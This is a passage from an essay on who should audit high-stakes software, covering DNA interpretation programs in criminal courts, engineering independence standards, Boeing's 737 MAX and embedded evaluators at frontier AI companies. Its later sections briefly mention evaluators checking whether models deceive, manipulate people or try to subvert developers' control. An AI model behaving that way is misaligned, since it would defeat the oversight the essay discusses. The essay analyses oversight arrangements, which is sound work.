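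Judges in Hawaii, New York and Louisiana have relied on the ruling, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. They may have found other parts of the opinion more persuasive than its treatment of Standard 018. Still, a later defendant who wants to contest the developer's compliance now has to argue against a precedent as well.

The Third Circuit left disagreements to cross-examination, which works only if the case goes to trial. Anderson pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the dispute over Standard 018. In *Ortiz*, Curiel doubted that even a trial would have been enough, because jurors who decided there were six contributors would still find it hard to disregard the DNA result.

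The defence also needs people who can read a validation report. The Legal Aid Society in New York has a DNA unit that supports more than 1,000 lawyers, but many defendants have nothing comparable. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Probabilistic Genotyping* (2024), the forensic consultant Norah Rudin said that independent experts struggle to get access to commercial programs, especially if the manufacturer sees those experts as competitors. Written decisions probably overstate how closely courts examine validation, because they tend to come from cases in which the defence could mount a challenge.

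Even in the most thorough of these cases, the judges compared the sample with what someone had tested and did not ask whether a developer had carried out part of a laboratory's internal validation. That omission could matter in a case like *Ortiz*, where Curiel was able to cite a 45% miscount rate because the San Diego laboratory had recorded its own analyst's estimates. If the developer's staff had made the estimates, or if the laboratory had entered the true numbers, the defence would have had no such figure.

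## Audits by the developer: arguments for and against

Courts have often accepted a developer's studies of its own program. Engineers tend to be more cautious with safety-critical systems, where an error can deprive someone of life, health or liberty. They expect the developer to test extensively, but the more harm a failure could do, the less they rely on the developer's word alone.

### Access and expertise

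A developer can inspect the source code, the training data and abandoned versions, while someone who has only the finished program can do little more than enter data and look at the results. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this argument for AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and proposed that a company's own staff audit a system throughout its development. They argued that problems can be difficult or impossible to trace to their source once a system is in use.

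But outsiders usually lack access because nobody has given it to them, and a rule can require it. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Its first part (International Electrotechnical Commission, 1997) requires that assessors have access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information and equipment. Some AI companies now give selected outside evaluators similar access. Gill and colleagues write that the STRmix manuals contain all the information about the program's models and validation, and that defence teams can read them under a non-disclosure agreement.

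Access doesn't make an outsider competent, though. A statistician who spends a week with the manuals will not know which parts of the program have caused trouble before, and few people could follow the mathematics at all. The developer's familiarity with the program is an advantage, but it can also make errors harder to see. The engineering body IEEE (2005), in the 2004 edition of its standard IEEE 1012, recommends a fresh viewpoint to catch "subtle errors overlooked by those too close to the solution". The developer's expertise is therefore a good reason for it to test its program, but doesn't justify excluding other testers.

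### Testing during design

Faults are cheapest to fix early. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) makes this point in US government guidance on mining equipment, and it applies at least as strongly to DNA software. A developer that finds a wrong formula before release has to change some code. If it finds the error after release, it also has to notify every customer, and laboratories may have to recalculate results that courts have already heard.

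Independent assessors can also work during development. The IEC allows an assessment after each phase and requires one before the system can endanger anyone. According to Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, an external company often does the assessment, and early assessments are advisable because critical design errors may be expensive to discover later.

However, Lundteigen's description also shows that such an assessor can cover very little. One or two people typically prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site and spot-check the main documents. A developer can rerun thousands of tests after every code change. Outside review during design is useful alongside that testing but can't replace it.

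### One large study instead of many small ones

A developer can pool data from many laboratories to measure errors that are too rare for each laboratory to measure in its own small study. The best example is *Internal validation of STRmix™ – A multi laboratory response to PCAST* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018), a 31-laboratory study that judges considered in *Lewis* and *Ortiz*. PCAST is the group of presidential science advisers whose 2016 report the defence cited in *Lewis*.

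The laboratories sent in 2,825 mixtures from their internal validations, produced with eight DNA test kits. They also sent their own STRmix settings and their analysts' estimates of how many people had contributed to each mixture, made without knowing the true number. Staff at ESR, the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, then ran the program on all the mixtures.

Of about 20 million comparisons with simulated non-contributors, only 20 gave a likelihood ratio above 10,000, and the highest was about 506,000. If the program's model is right, at most one unrelated non-contributor in 10,000 should reach that level, or 2,000 in 20 million. The result is well within that limit, and no single laboratory could have shown this nearly as well.

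Even so, the study was too small for the rarest errors to appear. The average ratio for non-contributors was 0.12 instead of the expected 1. Bright and colleagues explain that the genotypes that would have produced the highest ratios never came up in the simulation.

Pooling also helped least with the hardest samples. The analysis treated only 98 mixtures as five-person mixtures. They came from six laboratories, one of which supplied 55, and they contained 14 different combinations of people. PCAST had criticised earlier studies of complex mixtures for using only a few sets of people.

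Bright and colleagues write that for non-contributors "the only risk is overestimation" of the number of people in the mixture, and prosecutors in *Ortiz* made a similar argument. Yet in six of the 20 highest false results, including one of about 134,000, the laboratory had entered too few people, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Undercounting may not have caused these results, because a non-contributor can match by chance no matter what number the analyst enters. Finding out would require rerunning the six mixtures with the true number, which the published experiments did not include.

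Bright and colleagues include STRmix's developers and other ESR staff, but most of the rest work for the laboratories that supplied the data. They say that the developers neither generated nor chose the other laboratories' data and left nothing out of the results. That largely addresses the suspicion that a developer would pick easy samples. PCAST, however, wanted research by, or at least with, groups that had "no stake in the outcome", and the study does not quite meet that criterion. Of the 31 laboratories, 28 were already using STRmix in casework, and a bad result would have cast doubt on reports they had already issued.

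Because one team ran the software, the study also could not show how much results vary between laboratories. Kalafut (2022) described a later project in which eight laboratories used 115 mixtures to produce more than 61 million likelihood ratios. The project aimed partly to find out whether laboratories could analyse each other's case samples. If they can, that would be better evidence that a pooled error rate applies to a particular laboratory, though the laboratory would still have to check its own conditions.

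### Liability

When several organisations share an audit, each can blame the others if it goes wrong. A developer that does the whole audit has nobody else to blame, so a person harmed by a fault knows whom to sue, and the developer has a strong financial reason to be careful.

This works only if the injured person finds out about the error. A defendant cannot tell that a likelihood ratio was ten times too high, and the developer may be the only party that can. The laboratory also remains responsible for its own evidence when it hands over the testing.

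Industry has found a way to assign responsibility clearly without giving one party all the work. For safety systems in plants such as refineries, The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that the owner or end user must ensure that assessments take place, while suppliers must also comply with the relevant clauses. The developer can still be liable for false statements in its own test reports, so it keeps most of its incentive to report accurately.

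### Who chooses the tests and defines failure

The main argument against developer audits is that the developer earns money if the product passes, and it also decides which conditions to test and which results count as failures. This can bias the audit even when the developer is honest, because a study involves many small choices and reasonable people tend to make them in their own favour.

For example, Bright and colleagues describe the effect of a wrong number of contributors on the ratio for a true contributor as "either correct or conservative", where conservative means that the error weakens the evidence against that person. This definition is sensible if the person is the defendant. But if a defendant claims that somebody else held the gun, falsely excluding that person, such as the landlord in *Lewis*, can hurt the defence. Bright and colleagues report false exclusions openly, so readers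 can disagree with the label, but a defence expert would probably not have chosen it.

The study also omitted one of PCAST's four questions: when and why the program's results differ substantially from those of other methods. Bright and colleagues said that work on this question was under way, and there may have been good practical reasons to do it separately, but the developer of a commercial program has the most to lose from this comparison.

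None of this shows that developers' figures are generally wrong. Outside studies supported some of Epic's figures and not others, but a hospital could not have told which to trust from the figures alone. Publishing the data helps, but even complete data from a developer's tests omit the tests it never thought to run.

### The STRmix coding faults

In 2015, Australian newspapers reported that a coding fault in STRmix had affected DNA evidence in criminal cases. Queensland Health, a state agency, had told Forensic Science South Australia, one of the program's developers, about a case in December 2014. STRmix's *Statement relating to STRmix™ miscodes* (2016) described the fault and disputed parts of the press coverage.

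The fault occurred only under an unusual combination of conditions. The analyst had to assume that a known person, such as the victim, had contributed to the sample, and the explanation that included the suspect also had to include at least one unknown person. That unknown person had to be someone who could have the same DNA profile as the victim, and the suspect had to fit the sample at every marker. These conditions could arise when the analyst entered more contributors than the visible peaks required. The likelihood ratio could then be about ten times too high or too low.

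Forensic Science South Australia checked about 17,000 calculations and found 15 that met the conditions. All 15 ratios moved in the defendant's favour when it recalculated them. It reissued five statements containing six ratios. The largest change among these was a fall from about 12.6 million to about 500,000, although some of the difference may come from random variation between runs. ESR found seven profiles out of about 3,700 that needed a closer look. The evidence weakened in these too, but ESR judged that the changes did not matter in the context of the cases and reissued nothing.

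The developers give no total for Queensland, where the fault came to light. In a separate summary of coding faults, STRmix says very few ratios changed "outside Queensland", which suggests the number there was higher. The developers know of no resulting false inclusions or retrials. Even a ratio of 500,000 is strong evidence, so the practical effect in the cases they describe was probably small.

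Outsiders found the faults, which is more revealing than how large the faults were. Queensland Health raised the 2014 case, and an outside laboratory had found an earlier, very minor fault by repeating calculations by hand. The developers were quickest to work out the cause and repair it. They issued a corrected version within a week and told all their customers.

According to STRmix's summary, the developers had not specifically tested the conditions that trigger the fault when they did their developmental validation, because they thought those conditions quite unlikely to occur. In the 2016 statement they acknowledge that how often the fault occurs depends on the operator and the laboratory as well as the software. A laboratory whose analysts often allow for an extra contributor would trigger it more often than one whose analysts enter the minimum number. The developers knew the code best,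 but to find this mistake in it they would have had to anticipate how many contributors analysts would enter.

The episode supports having several groups with different habits use and check the same program. It also supports publishing the formulas, because without them no outsider could have recalculated a result by hand. It does not clearly support testing by laboratories, since the fault surfaced in a case and not in anyone's internal validation.

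By May 2024, STRmix's summary had grown to 15 coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio. In one, a count could exceed the largest number the software could store, about 2.15 billion. Most such runs ended in an error message, but a few could finish with a wrong ratio, possibly one that excluded a true contributor. The developers had corrected this fault in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. A long public list is weak evidence that a program is unusually faulty, because a developer that looked less hard or disclosed less would have a shorter one.

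### Three kinds of independence

IEEE divides independence into three parts, each of which an auditor can have to a different degree. Technical independence means that the people checking the software did not help to develop it, form their own understanding of the problem and preferably use their own tools. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the budget, so it cannot end an awkward investigation by diverting its funds.

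IEEE describes five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who checks the software | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation that the main contractor selects and supervises | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
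| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The three parts can fail separately. New York's laboratory had its own managers and budget when it validated STRmix in 2021, but it compared the program's results with those of a spreadsheet from the developer. IEEE recommends that checkers who share a tool with the developer first test whether errors in the tool could hide errors in the software. Money can be a problem even when the checkers are skilled and separate. In a review of Space Shuttle software, the National Academies warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent checks when they should increase them.

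IEEE says that regulations and standards generally require the classical arrangement for the most critical software, where an error could cause loss of life or extensive social or financial loss. It says organisations use the internal arrangement when the degree of independence "is not explicitly stated" and they value staff knowledge more than objectivity. The AAFS Standards Board cited IEEE 1012 only for information and set no degree of independence for developmental validation, so on IEEE's account it would not be surprising if developers checked their own DNA software.

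The annex that contains these definitions is informative, so it does not require a developer that follows the 2004 edition to adopt any of the five arrangements. IEEE has since replaced that edition, most recently with IEEE 1012-2024, published in 2025.

### More independence as the risk rises

The IEC goes further than IEEE by recommending a minimum degree of independence for each level of harm. These recommendations cover functional safety assessments, in which an assessor judges whether a system is safe enough and recommends accepting or rejecting it. They apply unless a standard for a particular industry specifies otherwise, so the choice is not left entirely to the developer when the industry's standard does not cover independence.

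| Typical consequence of a failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A separate person |
| One death, or serious permanent injury to one or more people | A separate person or a separate department |
| Several deaths | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| Very many deaths | A separate organisation |

Where there are two options, the more independent one is appropriate if the design or technology is new, the system is complex or the developer has little experience with similar designs. A company that chooses less independence than the IEC recommends should explain why in writing. A second table has the same steps, based on how reliable the safety system must be. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows that the IEC kept these steps in its 2010 edition.

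The IEC accepts an in-house group as a "separate organisation" if it has the right skills and its management and resources are separate from those of the main development team. This is practical for large manufacturers, but it means the IEC's highest level does not guarantee an auditor without a financial interest in the company's success.

The IEC's categories concern injury and death, so it is unclear where a wrongful conviction belongs. The IEC leaves each industry to define its own categories before using the table. The long imprisonment of one innocent person seems comparable to a serious permanent injury, which would require at least a separate person. But laboratories have used STRmix in hundreds of thousands of cases, and the same fault could affect many defendants before anyone noticed. That risk and the software's complexity both favour a separate organisation, at least to check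 the parts that every laboratory shares.

### Delegation in aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a good test of the case for developer audits because the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has tried a similar system on a large scale. It authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft, have access to the design and can raise problems while engineers are still working on it.

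Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false data from a sensor. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found "multiple instances" in which Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had failed to alert the agency to potential safety or certification problems. According to Business Jet Traveler's account of the report, one of them raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing did not make adequate design changes in response.

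Boeing also had test results that the FAA needed. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing had withheld this result from the FAA, its customers and 737 MAX pilots.

The argument from expertise was partly right. People at Boeing noticed the danger years before the first crash, and an outside assessor who visited for two days might well have missed it. But the warning did not get from employees to the regulator. In IEEE's terms, the main weakness was managerial, because the checkers worked for the company whose product they were checking and did not report freely to anyone else.

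The regulator also failed to act independently. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) says that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". A separate organisation with its own staff offers little protection if its managers give way to the developer. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that the House report came from the committee's Democratic staff, so readers might give more weight to the test data and the documented warnings than to its overall verdict on Boeing or the FAA.

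Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act for it, restricted delegation for critical design features and prohibited company supervisors from interfering with those employees' work. These changes address the managerial weakness while keeping the benefits of inside knowledge.

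The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for its own new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. It restored that authority for both in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review, as Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) says the change covers all new aircraft of the two types.

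The decision is not strong evidence that a manufacturer can safely judge a new design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is fit to fly and matches a design the FAA has already approved, so the inspector has detailed requirements to check against. The failures over MCAS occurred earlier, when people had to decide whether the design was safe and whether the assumptions about pilots were realistic. Those decisions depended much more on the developer's judgement than a certificate inspection does.

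### Audit tasks that developers should keep

The developer should check the code and mathematics of every version before release, because it can test each change as programmers make it. It should also permanently keep a test for every fault it has corrected. Such a test for the storage limit in STRmix would probably have caught the error when it returned. If the software's results can lead to imprisonment, a separate organisation should check the developer's work too and choose some of the tests itself. For instance, it might ask laboratories about their unusual practices and try combinations of inputs that the developer considers unlikely.

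Developers are also well placed to pool data, provided the laboratories select the samples and supply their own analysts' estimates, as they did for Bright and colleagues. The pooled data should be available to researchers with no stake in the result, who could repeat the analysis and study questions the developer left out.

A third task is to investigate reported faults and warn every user. Usually only the developer can repair the program, and it knows who its customers are. But it should not be the only one to hear about problems. Employees who test the software need a protected way to report serious concerns outside the company, because at Boeing an internal warning never left the company.

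The developer should not decide how many errors are acceptable in a criminal case or a hospital ward, or give final approval for use there. It can supply the error rates, but it gains from a higher limit on errors and does not bear the consequences of a wrong answer the way a defendant or a patient does.

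## Audits by third parties: independence, payment and access

An outside auditor is of little use if the organisation under audit can control it. A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that reports bad news, withhold important records or stop the auditor from publishing. IEEE would call such an auditor technically independent, but not managerially or financially independent. How much readers can learn from an outside audit therefore depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and who decides what to publish.

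### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor selection and payment comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which some plants no longer chose or paid their own auditors.

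The existing system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which was less than it would usually cost to take the readings, so some auditors had presumably not taken them all.

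The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system in which the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. The fee covered measurement costs and a modest profit. An independent technical agency then repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20%, but the visits were unannounced. At the start of the second year, the auditors learned that their pay would also depend on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

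| Measure | Old system | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit | 29% | Down 23 percentage points, or 80% |
| Auditors' readings compared with re-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Actual pollution, about six months after the last audit visit | | Down 0.21 standard deviations |

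Under the old system, many readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would presumably attract less attention from the regulator than much lower readings. Under the new one, auditors reported more pollution relative to the re-checks, while the plants emitted less. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most. They also risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

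Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. The false readings therefore cannot all have come from a few dishonest firms that the new system happened to exclude. But because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or re-checks. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped.

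### How far the Gujarat result applies to software

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest is much the same wherever an organisation picks and pays its own auditor, as employers do under New York City's law on hiring software, but the remedy is harder to transfer.

Software is easier to re-check in one respect, because a second team can run a DNA program on the same data files with the same settings. Any difference in results beyond the program's normal variation between runs needs an explanation. In Gujarat, by contrast, the technical agency measured a plant days or weeks after the auditor, when its emissions might have changed.

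However, the Gujarat auditors had a legal limit to measure against, whereas Standard 018 gives no maximum error rate for DNA software. An auditor can therefore please a client without falsifying anything, by testing easy mixtures and describing the results as satisfactory. A second team that repeats the same tests will get the same favorable results, so a re-check of software should include new samples that neither the auditor nor the client has chosen.

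The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or fine it. If nobody acts when a software audit finds problems, more honest reporting may change very little. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health. It similarly argues that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that the results depend on the surrounding institutions.

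Central payment could work for DNA software. Every laboratory with a licence could pay a small amount into a common fund, and a body with no stake in the program could use the fund to hire auditors. Random assignment would be harder, because it requires several qualified auditors and few people have the necessary skills.

### The source code of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

Before adopting STRmix, New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The office was both developer and laboratory, and it also validated the program. It used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases, and for over five years no defence expert could examine the code.

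In 2016 a federal judge gave a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, access to FST. Adams, who later worked on the study by Jin and colleagues, found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. The function added up the population frequencies of the alleles observed at a marker. If the total reached 97%, FST left that marker out of the calculation.

Leaving out a marker changes the result because the software multiplies the likelihood ratios from all of them. Suppose three markers give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.5. The product is 100, but without the third marker, which favours the defendant, it is 200. Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, measured this effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function that leaves out markers was triggered in 104 of 439 samples, and it shifted results towards including people whose DNA was not in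 the sample.

The laboratory defended FST as reliable, and its position has some merit. The effect on many individual results was probably small, because a marker at which the observed alleles cover 97% of the population does little to distinguish one person from another. Adams co-wrote the 2019 paper, and other co-authors worked for the defence, so they had reasons to stress the fault. But the description of a program that courts rely on should include even harmless functions, and FST's description omitted this one.

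The episode also bears on the Third Circuit's view in *Anderson* that the defence could test TrueAllele without its code. FST's function affected almost a quarter of the validation samples, so an outsider with the program, the samples and the published formulas might well have noticed a discrepancy by recalculating some results. Reading the code revealed the exact condition that caused the discrepancy. Defence experts had neither kind of access for years, and the laboratory, which had both, told no one about the function.

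### Independent studies and public data

In their 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, the president's science advisers, PCAST, accepted that developers of DNA software should test their own methods, but said that scientific validity also requires evaluation by groups that did not develop them. They wanted several such groups to test each program on a wide range of DNA mixtures and establish its limits.

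To audit a program, independent groups need data as well as permission. In their 2024 review for NIST, which the defence cited in *Anderson*, Butler and colleagues found too little public data for an independent assessment. This does not mean that the software is unreliable. Laboratories have large amounts of validation data, but an outsider who wants to know how often a program fails on five-person mixtures usually cannot get it.

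DNA profiles are personal information, so sharing them requires caution. But laboratories make validation samples from people they know, and could ask them for consent to share the profiles with researchers. A statistician could then check a laboratory's conclusions without visiting it, and this would cost much less than a new study.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Data are even scarcer for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because much of the evidence exists only inside a few companies. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors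 its models, which a test of the finished product cannot reveal. Apollo Research evaluates models and was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a company, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, and it resembles the case for checking a safety system during design.

In early 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

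Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, but could let outsiders see it and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company could not veto their reports.

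Anthropic's loss of its veto was a real change. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither. For its summary of a test of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a draft that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final text. Readers of such a summary have to trust that METR would have refused to approve a misleading edit.

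OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. For example, METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

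Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models and selected internal tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, at least one of which it will study.

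Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

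| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access for a team of six | Access limited to an agreed task, such as one training run for METR or selected tests for Transluce |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose how they affect its findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
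| Other limits on publication | No veto | Apollo needs confirmation or independent evidence for employees' statements; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Delay | METR published its first large assessment a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request delays |

The rule about employees' statements could matter a great deal. METR's report drew on about fifteen interviews it held at Anthropic. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas with AI's help. Apollo could not publish a similar remark from an OpenAI employee without confirmation. OpenAI has a reason to require this, since one employee may be mistaken about what the company does, but the rule also gives it some control over criticism that employees voice only in conversation.

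Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangement does not fulfil a September pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the arrangement because nobody forced OpenAI to accept it. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

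### METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the pace of research

METR's work at Anthropic has already tested whether an evaluator will contradict the company that gives it access. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, which cover the risk that AI might speed up AI research so much that people no longer have time to notice problems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, of less than a factor of two. METR also saw the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

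METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

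The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, so the public wording was not plainly false. The problem was its emphasis, because readers learned that the company was below 2 but not that the company thought it might be above 2. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a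 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The range is so wide that readers would want to see what else persuaded METR, but they mostly cannot. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list much of what was missing. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

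Anthropic has largely accepted the results. According to Brinsa, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) is a letter of 4 December from the head of Anthropic's UK office to a committee of the British Parliament. In it, White wrote that the company "broadly" agreed with the acceleration assessment. White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. White did not address the wording of the August report in the letter, and refused the committee's request for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment.

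The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that Anthropic might have good commercial reasons not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show the material to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

### Secrecy

Byrne's distinction largely resolves the objection that outside audits would expose trade secrets, because a company can keep information from its competitors without keeping it from everyone. For example, FST's code first went to a defence expert under a court order, and the STRmix developers let defence teams read its manuals under a non-disclosure agreement.

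Confidential review has a drawback, though, because the public has to trust the reviewer as well as the company. It works best if a second reader with different interests sees the same evidence. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce partly provides for this, since the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's executives but not of the organisation as a whole. A parliamentary committee is further removed from the company but might need technical help to judge the evidence. A government body with its own AI researchers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could provide that help.

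The right to describe redactions is also valuable. If a laboratory could state in its validation report that the developer had withheld certain results, a defence expert would at least know what to ask for.

### Cost and the shortage of auditors

METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That is a small expense for a company that builds frontier models but would be a large one for a county crime laboratory. Laboratories could share the cost of one outside audit of each major version of a DNA program.

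Not every system needs the deepest kind of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could learn from the level how much confidence an audit justifies, which they can't learn from the word "audited" alone. A company would also find it harder to present a short review of its documents as a full investigation.

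The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the same few organisations appear in most announcements of this kind. The policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage, because a less experienced team can rerun a well-documented test that it could not have designed.

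Random assignment would achieve little while there are so few evaluators, especially because they specialise. It would make no sense, for example, to assign Goodfire's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, to review a company's security procedures. A public body could still choose among the evaluators qualified for each task, which would at least take the choice away from the company.

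### Capture

Auditors may also become too close to the people they audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to withdraw.

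METR's published work is some evidence against the charge, because it includes criticism that an evaluator wanting only to please its host would be unlikely to publish. Before the November disagreement, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered weak evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

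In both reviews, however, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low. It may well have been right, and in May it cited its own evidence for agreeing. But METR's willingness to criticise an argument does not prove that it would announce, against the company's wishes, that a model was too dangerous to use. An evaluator would face much more pressure in that situation, and no published review has yet tested how one would respond.

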